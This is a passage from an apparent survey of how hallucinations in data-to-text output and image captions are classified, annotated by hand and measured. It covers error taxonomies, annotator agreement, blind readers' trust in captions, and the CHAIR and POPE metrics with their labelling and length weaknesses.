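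The categories also ignore how much a text adds or leaves out. "A Norwegian restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" are both contradictory, although the shorter phrase also drops the price. The problem is worse for long texts. A 300-word match report with one wrong score falls into the same category as a report in which every score is wrong. Judges can avoid this by labelling each claim as supported, independent or contradictory. They also need a separate check for omissions, because a single claim rarely expresses a whole record. Dušek and Kasner look for omissions one fact at a time, which shows which facts are missing, but they check the whole text for hallucination at once.

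The logical categories also do not depend on what a text is about. Van Deemter points out that "The cat is on the mat" and "x is a veggie restaurant" would both be classed as logically independent, although the first probably comes from a broken system and the second from one that guesses. The categories do not reflect how serious an error is either, so a system that writes treatment advice for doctors would need further categories for medical significance. Van Deemter considers these limits acceptable as long as evaluators know about them. That is reasonable for a first sorting of errors, but the counts should not be the only basis for judging whether a system is safe to use.

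Figurative and implied meanings are harder to classify. Van Deemter wants judges to interpret metaphors and implicatures (what a speaker suggests without stating it) before they test for entailment. Otherwise "wall-to-wall sunshine" would count as logically independent of a record of sunny weather. Implicature matters especially for omissions. If a forecast leaves out an approaching hurricane, everything in it may be true, and a judge relying on logic alone would classify it as merely too weak. But listeners will conclude that no hurricane is coming, so an omission can do as much harm as an invented fact. Van Deemter also describes half-truths, such as a man boasting about his permanent job at a company he knows is almost bankrupt.

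### Classifying errors by their repair

*Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation* (Huidrom, 2025) defines errors by the change that would correct them. Correcting an omission means adding content to the output, correcting an addition means removing content, and correcting a substitution means replacing content that was meant to express part of the input but does so wrongly. Three of van Deemter's sentences have clear repairs: adding the low price to "an Italian restaurant", deleting "veggie" from "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", and replacing "Norwegian" with "Italian". For "a veggie restaurant", a judge has to guess whether "veggie" was meant to express the cuisine, which would make it a substitution, or is an addition in a sentence that also omits the cuisine.

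Some errors have several possible repairs. Thomson and Reiter give the example of a report in which Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds. He had 14 points and 1 rebound, and the reported figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark two incorrect numbers or one incorrect name. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors, but two readings can tie for the fewest. For example, changing either the player or the team would make "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" true.

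Huidrom treats the kind of expression as a separate dimension. A judge can label an error as an omission, addition or substitution, and also record its severity and whether it concerns a name, a number or a negation. The Rockets' "(18-4)" is then a substitution that involves a number, and the invented winning streak is an addition. Thomson and Reiter's categories can therefore complement the logical ones, because they describe the kind of expression that is wrong.

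Huidrom and Belz's *A Survey of Recent Error Annotation Schemes for Automatically Generated Text* found little agreement about how many error types to distinguish or how finely to divide them. Huidrom's thesis reports that 11 of 22 surveyed papers named error types without defining them. Only two papers had compatible definitions, and they shared a first author. These figures probably overstate the confusion in research on generated text, because half of the 22 papers dealt with errors in human writing, including eight of the 11 that gave no definitions.

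Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, concluded that a compact shared scheme is possible, although consensus is weaker at the lower levels. The top level of their scheme consists of omission, addition and substitution. The scheme draws on 15 earlier ones, including ten for machine translation and two for data-to-text generation but none for image captioning, so its fit to captions needs to be examined separately.

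Liu and colleagues describe the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination as standard, but *HalluLens* (2025) redefines both terms. Under its definitions, extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic ones either contradict the input or lack support in it. An invented "veggie", which is extrinsic under the older definition, could therefore count as intrinsic.

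Counting intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations separately, in the older sense of those terms, can reveal changes that a single total would hide. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues, 2023) shows a generated summary of a chart about road rage. The summary states that 4% of drivers had received a rude gesture, but the chart gives 53%, and the 4% belongs to drivers who got out of their vehicles to confront someone. This is an intrinsic hallucination. The summary also states that all the participants had a valid US driving licence, which is extrinsic because the chart neither supports nor contradicts it.

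Of 50 summaries from an earlier system, 22 contained intrinsic hallucinations and 13 contained extrinsic ones. A different model was then trained on the same collection of charts, with an input format that included the chart's title and put each value next to its label. Of 50 summaries from this model, none contained intrinsic hallucinations, but 18 contained extrinsic ones. The new system rarely misread charts but still added outside information. Because both the model and the format changed, this comparison cannot show how much the format contributed.

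### Captions need support in only one direction

A picture never follows from its caption. For example, nobody could reconstruct the photograph from "A woman is talking on a cell phone". Even a perfect caption is therefore "too weak" in van Deemter's classification, but this is not an error. A caption that mentions a bench not in the picture is not "too strong", because it also leaves out most of the scene. Apart from tautologies and self-contradictions, only three relations are possible: the caption follows from the picture, contradicts it or is logically independent of it.

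Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, apply this one-way requirement in a dataset of 20,000 texts in four languages about images. Their annotators judge whether a text is correct, not whether it describes everything in the image. They mark factual claims that nobody could verify from the image, but not expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like".

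Omission is harder to define for captions than for records. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) names hallucination and omission as the two errors that vision-language models make, and defines omission as failing to capture a concept that is present in the image. Taken literally, this definition would find countless omissions in any caption. *HAD* (2025) limits omission to tasks that require a complete representation of the input, which is more workable, although it classifies omission as a kind of hallucination. Keeping the two separate is clearer because a system can reduce one by increasing the other. For example, a caption with fewer details omits more but has fewer chances to be wrong.

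An evaluator needs a list of the content that the text has to express. In ToTTo, the highlighted cells provide one. Dušek and Kasner recommend checking the text against the selected facts for both hallucinations and omissions when the selection is explicit, and only for hallucinations when the system chooses what to mention. For a photograph, someone has to write the list with a purpose in mind. For example, a caption for a blind pedestrian should mention an approaching car but can leave out the colour of the buildings.

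### Types of error in captions

Most classifications of caption errors start with objects, attributes and relations, which are also the components of SPICE, an automatic measure of caption quality. *ZINA* (2025) adds to these three another two types from earlier work, text and facts. It also adds number, because a trial annotation of 200 samples turned up frequent number errors. The trial found frequent grammar errors too, but *ZINA* leaves out grammar because definitions of hallucination generally exclude it.

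The following types are the most common. Several of the examples come from *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in captions.

- An object error mentions something that is not in the picture, such as the bench, or misidentifies something that is, such as a dog described as a cat.
- An attribute error gives an object the wrong property, as when a red car becomes blue.
- A count error gives the wrong number, such as three people when the picture shows two.
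- A relation error misstates how things are connected, as in "a man riding a horse" when he is standing next to it.
- An action error misstates what someone is doing. *CaptionQA* (2025) gives the example of "running" for a person who is stationary.

Many schemes add a type for misread text, such as the name on a shop sign. Some also have a type for errors about the whole scene, such as describing a white sand beach as snow-covered.

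Schemes draw the boundaries between these types differently. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) treats actions and quantities as attributes. *HalLoc* (2025) divides actions by the number of objects involved, so "sleeping woman" describes an attribute and "man holding an apple" a relation. In *HalluScope* (2026), a wrong count is an attribute error, but a wrong comparison of quantities, such as "more cups than plates", is a relation error. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both number and position as attributes, whereas *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) puts number at the object level and uses a wrong spatial relation as an example of a scene-level error. The table applies these rules to two simple errors.

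| Scheme | "Three people" when there are two | "A cup on the table" when it is on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| *HalDec-Bench* | number | location |
| *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* | attribute | relation |
| *HalluScope* | attribute | relation |
| *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* | attribute | attribute |
| *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* | object | scene |

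A low rate of attribute errors under one scheme is therefore weak evidence of a low rate under another. Even object errors cannot be compared reliably, because *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* treats a cat described as a dog as an attribute error. Totals are easier to compare, as long as evaluators agree on what counts as one error. "Sitting on a wooden bench" could contain a wrong object, material and relation. When an object does not exist, *HalLoc* counts only that object and ignores the attributes and relations that depend on it. This is sensible because removing the bench also removes the other errors.

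Mickus and colleagues avoid many of these boundary disputes by using the same categories for objects, properties and events. Anything not in the image is an invention, and anything present but wrongly described is a mischaracterization. Miscounting, misread text and other errors have their own labels. Invention and mischaracterization correspond roughly to Huidrom's addition and substitution, and the boundary between them can also be unclear. In one example, a model described a black sheep grazing. All three annotators marked the black sheep as an invention, but an automatic judge had initially labeled it a mischaracterization.

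### When a picture shows nothing

Huidrom equates extrinsic hallucination with addition and intrinsic hallucination with substitution. This works fairly well for records, where a contradiction usually involves a conflicting value, such as "Norwegian" in the output where the record has "Italian", or 4 losses where the table has 5. If the record has no corresponding value, it usually neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

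A photograph can contradict a claim without showing what should replace it. If a caption mentions a bench but the photograph clearly shows a woman standing with no bench, the bench is an intrinsic hallucination because the photograph contradicts it. It is also an addition, because deleting it corrects the caption. Huidrom's thesis classifies invented objects in captions as additions, which correctly describes the repair but does not make the objects extrinsic hallucinations.

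If the photograph showed only the woman's head and shoulders, the same caption would contain an extrinsic hallucination. Many pictures fall between these two cases because a crowd or a shadow covers the place where the bench might be. Actions are also hard to classify because a still photograph does not record movement. Motion blur or a runner's stride can support "running", and a seated pose rules it out, but some poses fit both running and standing still.

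Judges of captions can first record why a claim fails, then use that reason to classify the error as intrinsic or extrinsic. The error is intrinsic if the picture shows something different, such as a red car that the caption calls blue, or if it clearly shows that an object the caption mentions, such as a bench, is absent. The error is extrinsic if the picture doesn't settle the question. Judges will mostly disagree about whether an empty-looking area is visible enough to rule an object out.

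## Marking unsupported content by hand

To count hallucinations in these categories, evaluators need human annotators to compare each text with its source. An annotation protocol specifies what material the annotators should use, how much text each judgment covers and which labels to apply. It also sets out how to choose and train annotators, how many should judge each text, and how to handle disagreements.

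### What the annotators see and judge

To judge faithfulness, annotators need the same input the system received. If they also have the season's fixtures, they may accept a lucky guess about a team's next game. If they see a smaller or cropped copy of a photograph, they may mark a visible object as invented. A reference text is a poor substitute for the source, because people who write reference captions add their own guesses.

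Thomson and Reiter judge whether text is true in the real world rather than whether it is faithful to the input data. One reason is that systems may receive different data, so testing faithfulness could require a separate display for each system.

Annotators can judge a whole text, a sentence, a claim or a span, meaning the exact words that are wrong. The simplest choice is a yes/no label on the whole text. *Tone Matters* (2026) uses this for responses from vision-language models asked for details that are missing or illegible in an image. Annotators label a response hallucinatory if it fabricates specific details, such as names or numbers. They label it non-hallucinatory if it acknowledges that information is missing, refuses the request or expresses appropriate uncertainty. A single label works well when everything depends on one missing detail, but it is too coarse for a long match report.

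Annotators using a rating scale give each output an overall score. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) rated the accuracy of image descriptions by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at an average of 2.9 out of 3. The descriptions were evidently good overall, but readers cannot tell from an average how many contained an invented detail. A low score is also ambiguous, because it could reflect one serious error or several trivial ones.

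Smaller units give more information. Wiseman and colleagues showed people single sentences from basketball reports and asked them to count the facts that the game data supported and those that it contradicted. These two counts omit extrinsic hallucinations, which the data neither supports nor contradicts. People who see only single sentences also miss context errors, such as "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points".

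| Format | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label on a text | the share of texts with at least one error | treats one error and 20 errors alike |
| Rating scale | the overall impression a text makes | does not identify the errors |
| Label on each claim | the share of claims without support | depends on how annotators divide the text |
| Marked spans | the number, position and type of errors | slow, and one error can have several valid markings |

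### Thomson and Reiter's protocol

Thomson and Reiter designed their protocol as a gold standard for testing cheaper methods. They applied it to 21 basketball reports averaging 289 words, seven from each of three neural systems.

The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only highly rated workers with US bachelor's degrees were eligible. Candidates first annotated a text whose errors were known, and had to find at least 70% of them. Of the 18 people who took this test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three annotated all 21 reports. All were men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball.

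The annotators marked each error in a Word document, assigned it to one of the scheme's six categories and supplied a correction. Annotating one report took about 25 minutes, and each annotator received $8. With fees, each report cost about $30 and also took half an hour of a researcher's time. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators, but this raised the cost without changing the results much.

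They then merged the three sets of annotations by hand. They ignored small differences in span, such as between "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics". They corrected annotations that broke a written rule, such as one that marked "30-20" as a single error when both numbers were wrong. They settled the remaining disagreements by majority.

The merged annotations contain 418 errors, or about 20 per report. The table shows how often all three annotators chose the same category.

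| Category | Errors | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 |
| Name | 105 | 75 |
| Word | 80 | 29 |
| Context | 19 | 7 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |
| No majority | 21 | 0 |
| Total | 418 | 237 |

Thomson and Reiter report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 for annotators' agreement on the type of error. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement, and Fleiss' version allows more than two annotators. The annotators were unanimous on only 57% of the errors, even though the kappa is high.

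In the most common disagreement, one annotator had marked nothing. This happened with 103 of the 397 errors that had a majority category, and Thomson and Reiter found that the annotator had usually overlooked the error. On average, each annotator left about 9% of these errors unmarked. A single annotator would probably undercount errors, and even three can miss some, because a majority vote discards any error that only one of them notices.

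Annotators disagreed more about word errors than about number and name errors, partly because some basketball terms have no fixed meaning. Some annotators took "frontcourt" to mean two players and others three. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, because it complicated the task and annotators who thought they knew a term might not look it up.

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, applied the protocol to 90 reports and described similar trouble with "led". A player with 25 points and no rebounds or assists led in scoring, but one with 22 points, 10 rebounds and 10 assists arguably had the better game. They also told annotators to consult at most four previous games, which kept the work manageable but made season averages impossible to check.

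Some sentences were so garbled that the number of errors was uncertain. One report credited a Toronto Raptors player called "Dwyane Dragic" with a long list of statistics. Two annotators decided the sentence was about Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors. The third decided it was about Lou Williams and marked nine. The rule of choosing the fewest corrections favours the first reading, but annotators cannot easily check every possible set of corrections to find the smallest.

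Software can reduce the work of marking errors by hand. A team from Laval University had a program highlight possible errors before one person annotated the text. On 30 reports with 622 known errors, this method found 84% of the errors, and 88% of its markings were correct. Thomson and Reiter note that it was much quicker than the full protocol. However, it found only 24% of the statements labeled not checkable in the gold standard, and only 40% of its context markings were correct.

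### When the guidelines leave derived facts open

Careful annotators can disagree if the guidelines are incomplete. Suppose a system writes a report with ten claims about Orlando's 107–93 win against Detroit. Two annotators receive the game's statistics and one instruction: "Mark every claim that is not in the data."

| Claims | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Orlando scored 107 points; Detroit scored 93; Vučević scored 25; Vučević had 14 rebounds | supported | supported |
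| Orlando won by 14 points; all five Orlando starters scored in double digits; Vučević had a double-double | supported | unsupported |
| Orlando had won three of its last four games; Orlando would play the Clippers next; the crowd was delighted | unsupported | unsupported |

Annotator A accepts anything that follows from the data by arithmetic or definition, while annotator B accepts only what is written directly in a field. They agree on seven of the ten claims, so their raw agreement is 0.70.

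Some of this agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept the same overall proportions. Annotator A labels 70% of the claims as supported and annotator B labels 40%, so

pₑ = (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.46

κ = (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.44

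The text's hallucination rate is 30% by annotator A's labels and 60% by annotator B's. A third annotator would not solve the problem, because the majority label would depend on which interpretation that person preferred. The guidelines need a rule, such as "Accept a claim if it follows from the data by arithmetic or by the standard definition of a term." If both annotators apply the rule correctly, they agree on all ten claims and kappa rises to 1. Caption guidelines need similar rules, for instance on whether annotators may accept "mother" for a woman holding a baby.

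Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two annotators judge 100 claims. Both accept 95 and both reject one, and each rejects two that the other accepts. Raw agreement is 0.96, but kappa is only about 0.31, because almost all their agreement is on supported claims. Of the five claims that either rejected, they agreed on just one. Readers of a published evaluation therefore need both figures, preferably with the full table of labels.

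### What published evaluations report

Many evaluations do not provide this information. Schmidtova and colleagues screened 12,418 papers published at major language-processing venues between 2019 and 2024. From those that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation, they examined the 150 that used the terms most often. The 64 human evaluations they analysed include 31 of summarization and nine of data-to-text generation. They excluded tasks with images, so their results don't directly show how well researchers evaluate captions.

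Faithfulness to the source was the most common criterion. Only seven papers checked outputs against external knowledge, and for another 11, Schmidtova and colleagues could not tell what the annotators had compared the text with. Most often, annotators assigned category labels, including yes/no labels, as they did in 28 evaluations. Another 14 evaluations used rating scales, and in 12 the annotators marked spans of text.

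Five papers did not define hallucination, and some of the other papers' definitions are hard to apply. One definition assigns a score of 1 if a single thing is incorrect, with the note that "gibberish also gets this". Another, for medical texts, includes missing information that could lead to errors in treatment, so such an omission would raise the measured hallucination rate.

Annotator agreement figures were also missing for 27 of the 64 evaluations. Schmidtova and colleagues classed agreement in the other 37 as high (at least 0.61) in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. They suspect that researchers with poor agreement sometimes leave the figure out. Only 22 evaluations described any quality assurance, such as a pilot study or annotator training. Guidelines were available for 46, but only six included examples, which are the simplest way to show annotators how to treat a derived fact.

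The survey has a similar weakness, because only one author read each paper and the team did not measure agreement. But two authors later rechecked all the entries, and most of the findings concern whether a paper contains a piece of information, which is less open to interpretation than whether a claim has support.

Schmidtova and colleagues argue that reviewers shouldn't reject a study just because agreement is low, since some judgments are inherently subjective. This is reasonable if the researchers have tested their guidelines and examined the disagreements. Otherwise, low agreement could just as well come from a vague instruction like the one in the Orlando example.

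These gaps make it risky to compare hallucination rates from different papers. The same annotations can produce very different figures. The 418 errors in Thomson and Reiter's 21 reports amount to about 20 errors per report, or seven per 100 words. If each report were labeled only for whether it contained an error, the rate would probably be close to 100%. A rate of 20% might refer to texts, sentences or claims, and might or might not include true additions.

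Comparisons within one study are safer if the same annotators judge all the systems on the same inputs. In Thomson and Reiter's experiment, one system averaged 15.0 errors per report and the other two averaged 20.3 and 20.9. But each system wrote about different games, so Thomson and Reiter warn against treating these figures as a proper comparison.

### Readers who cannot check the source

Many people who rely on captions cannot compare them with the pictures, as annotators can. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, studied how such readers respond to errors. They first observed six blind or visually impaired Twitter users reading 14 posts with automatic captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned them that some captions would be incorrect.

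The participants still believed many of the false captions, and often invented explanations to make them fit. In one post, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of the text by imagining that the man was older. She had said she trusted the captions only about half the time and normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, but she said she probably would have shared this one.

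MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Each participant read ten posts with captions that included a statement of confidence. The statement emphasized either the chance that the caption was right or the chance that it was wrong, and used either percentages or ordinary words.

Emphasizing possible error made people more sceptical of captions that did not fit the post. Average trust in these captions was 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 when the wording emphasized correctness. Ratings of how much the captions helped people understand the image fell from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Using percentages rather than words made no significant difference.

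These effects are small, and they depend on whether a caption seems plausible in context. A caption can seem plausible even when the picture doesn't support it. For example, one caption described two otters as a bear, but it fitted its post because it appeared below a request for wildlife photographs. For captions that fitted their posts, wording that emphasized error slightly raised helpfulness ratings, from 3.8 to 4.0. A warning can therefore help readers question a strange caption without helping them find a plausible error.

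Newer models write much better descriptions, but their errors can be harder to notice. In a study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an application built on GPT-4o that described their photographs and answered follow-up questions. They produced 551 diary entries. On average, they rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5, although 22.2% of the answers to their questions were incorrect. When the questions involved text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one hallucination. Some were subtle, such as a medication dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

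The participants were all experienced users of such tools, so inexperience does not explain their trust. Current models may well make fewer of these errors. But the study shows why satisfaction and trust ratings cannot replace a comparison with the source, since a reader who can't see the label on a medicine bottle has no reason to rate a wrong dose lower than a correct one.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested a way for readers to find doubtful claims themselves. Blind and low-vision people already compare answers from several applications, retake photographs or ask sighted people for help, but this takes time. The researchers' prototype collected three descriptions of an image from each of three models and summarized where the nine agreed and differed. For example, a summary could describe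 a chair as "red, pink, or magenta".

In a study, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this approach as with a single description. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, and 14 of the 15 preferred to see the variations. The method shows disagreement between descriptions, which is only indirect evidence about the picture. If all nine descriptions mention a bench that isn't there, the summary will present it as a point of agreement.

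## Measuring invented objects in image captions

Annotating captions by hand is too slow and expensive for comparing many models on thousands of photographs. Invented objects are the easiest caption errors to count automatically, because MSCOCO already has labels for the objects in each picture. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues used these labels to create CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which researchers still report in 2026. Most later measures try to correct at least one of CHAIR's weaknesses.

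### How CHAIR works

CHAIR compares the objects that a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the photograph. It covers only MSCOCO's 80 object categories. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program splits the caption into words and changes plurals to singulars.
2. It matches words to categories with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". It treats compounds such as "hot dog" as single terms, so that the caption does not also seem to mention a dog.
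3. It builds a list of true objects from MSCOCO's labels for the photograph and from the captions that people wrote for it, which it processes in the same way.
4. It marks as hallucinated every object that the caption mentions but the list does not contain.

The results give two rates, one for objects and one for captions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

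Neural Baby Talk's caption, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. The bench is not in the picture, so one of three objects is wrong and CHAIRᵢ is 0.33. CHAIRₛ is 1, because the only caption contains an error. TopDown's caption, which mentions only the woman and the phone, scores 0 on both. For the two captions together, CHAIRᵢ is 0.2 (one of five mentions) and CHAIRₛ is 0.5 (one of two captions).

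The list of true objects needs both the MSCOCO labels and the human captions. For example, people use the word "table" for coffee tables and side tables as well as dining tables, but MSCOCO labels only dining tables. With the labels alone, a caption that correctly mentioned a coffee table would seem to contain a hallucination. The human captions usually prevent this, because someone who described the picture probably wrote "table" too. They are not enough on their own, since people rarely mention everything in a scene. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using just one source produced higher hallucination rates that were, in practice, incorrect. Mistakes about tables would have mattered a great deal, because "dining table" was the most frequently hallucinated object for all but one of their models.

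Combining the sources also makes CHAIR more lenient, because human captions can contain guesses like those van Miltenburg found. If a caption says a woman is sitting on a bench that is outside the frame, CHAIR does not penalize a model for inventing the same bench.

### The 2018 results

Rohrbach and colleagues ran CHAIR on captions that a range of models wrote for MSCOCO's standard test images. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions contained an invented object. Neural Baby Talk had the lowest rate. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on a harder test with objects that had not occurred together in its training captions.

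Researchers at the time mostly judged captions by their similarity to human captions, using scores such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE. These scores penalize wrong words, but a caption can make up for an invented object by matching the human captions elsewhere. The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while the correct caption scored 0.54. The bench caption also scored higher on SPICE, but the correct one scored slightly higher on METEOR.

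Some developers used reinforcement learning to train their models directly for higher CIDEr scores. This raised TopDown's score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Of the four other models that Rohrbach and colleagues compared in this way, two hallucinated more after the training, one hallucinated as much as before, and one slightly less. A higher CIDEr score is therefore not evidence that a model invents fewer objects.

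Combining CHAIR with the standard scores also brought them closer to human preferences. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated captions from five models for 500 images, with three people rating each caption from 1 to 5. The correlation between CIDEr and these ratings was 0.282, and adding 1 − CHAIRₛ raised it to 0.321. The same change raised the correlation for METEOR from 0.269 to 0.299 and for SPICE from 0.248 to 0.277. The gains are consistent but small, and even the combined scores correlate only weakly with people's ratings.

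### Errors in matching and labelling

CHAIR's most obvious limit is its fixed vocabulary. MSCOCO has no category for lamps or fences, so a model can invent either without affecting its score. The measure also ignores attributes and relations. If the photograph did show a bench, a caption that gave it the wrong colour or put the woman on the wrong side of it would still score 0, the best possible result.

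These omissions matter because models often make more mistakes about such details than about whether an object is present. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests models with questions about several images at once. GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged 78.4% on questions about whether objects were present, 67.1% on position, 57.8% on attributes and 49.1% on counting.

CHAIR matches words without regard to context, which causes false alarms. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, give the example of "toilet seat", which CHAIR counts as a chair because "seat" is on the synonym list. In another of their examples, a description of a fruit shop calls the display inviting for shoppers, and CHAIR records a hallucinated person even though the text does not claim that any shoppers are present. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination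 Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that CHAIR often counted the colour orange as the fruit, and removed the word from their main analysis. CHAIR can also miss real errors. If a photograph shows one person and the caption describes two, both mentions match the category "person", so neither counts as wrong.

Missing labels also cause false alarms, because CHAIR assumes that an object missing from an image's labels is absent from the image. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked 500 MSCOCO photographs and found objects that the original annotators had overlooked, including people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. CHAIR can therefore give a caption that correctly mentions the carrot a worse score than one that omits it.

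CHAIR does not measure coverage, meaning how many of the listed objects the captions mention. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could correctly name a single object in one picture, write "A natural scene" for every other picture and achieve a perfect score. For this reason, many researchers now report a measure of coverage.

### Longer captions contain more errors

The share of captions with an invented object depends heavily on caption length. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A caption that mentions three objects then has a 14% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption that mentions ten has a 40% chance, even though the model is equally reliable per object in both cases.

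Li, Du and colleagues (2023) showed in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* how much the wording of a request can matter. They asked vision-language models either to "generate a short caption" or to "provide a brief description" of MSCOCO images. The table shows the average caption length and CHAIRₛ for four of the models.

| Model | Short caption: length | Short caption: CHAIRₛ | Brief description: length | Brief description: CHAIRₛ |
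|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4% | 98.5 | 76.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |

The share of mentioned objects that are invented can also rise in longer descriptions. For LLaVA, this share, CHAIRᵢ, went from 10.5% to 18.8%. One likely reason is that invented objects tend to appear late in a text. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that in detailed descriptions by six models, a randomly chosen invented object came later in its description than a randomly chosen real one about 80% of the time, on average.

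Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious relationship between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. However, the captions averaged only about nine words, so their length probably varied too little for a strong effect to appear. Even in these short captions, invented objects tended to come towards the end.

### Asking yes-or-no questions

Li, Du and colleagues proposed a method that avoids both the parsing of captions and the effect of their length. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 MSCOCO photographs and six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The three versions of the test differ in how they select the absent objects:

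- The random version selects them at random from the categories without a label in that picture.
- The popular version selects the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial version selects the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the picture. For a desk with a laptop and a mouse, it might ask about a keyboard.

InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular version and 74.4% in the adversarial version. The decline suggests that models are more likely to report an absent object if it is common or would suit the scene. LLaVA's accuracy was close to 50% in all three versions because it answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions.

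POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). A model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 67%. F1 can make a useless model look mediocre, so readers also need to see how often the model answered "yes".

This weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li, Du and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of the question and four of the caption request. Its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, and they concluded that POPE was more stable. But LLaVA was a poor choice for this test, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about 67% under almost any wording.

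### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

POPE also inherits MSCOCO's labelling errors. Neuhaus and Hein had two people agree on a new label for every question, with a third option for ambiguous cases, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

| Original answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels included a scooter marked as a motorcycle and parsley marked as broccoli. Models often made the same mistakes as the original annotators and received credit for them. After the correction, the number of false "yes" answers in the random version almost doubled for most models.

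The ranking of the 17 models also changed. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place by average F1, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to second. Neuhaus and Hein add that many models still identified more than 90% of both present and absent objects correctly, so even the corrected test may not distinguish well between good models.

Labelling errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a system that can answer some questions after a single look at the image. POPE marked 234 of these quick answers as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and 56 were clear errors. CHAIR relies on labels from the same dataset, so it could also mark an accurate captioning model's output as wrong, although the human captions will supply some of the objects missing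 from the labels.

### Why a model can pass the questions and still invent objects

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture correctly and still invent objects when describing it. Kaul and colleagues showed one a photograph of bananas in a shop. The model correctly answered that there was no apple and no orange when they asked directly, but when they asked for a detailed description, it wrote that there were apples on the left and oranges in the middle and on the right.

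To answer a direct question, the model makes one decision about one named object. When it describes an image, it chooses which objects to mention, and each choice depends partly on the words it has already written. After a sentence about bananas on display in a fruit shop, for example, "apples" and "oranges" are likely words. A long description involves many such choices, and any of them can be wrong.

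If a photograph has labels for three of the 80 categories, each version of POPE asks about only three of the 77 that are absent. Kaul and colleagues found that asking about so few greatly underestimates how often models give false "yes" answers. A model may also invent an object that no question mentions, or one outside the 80 categories.

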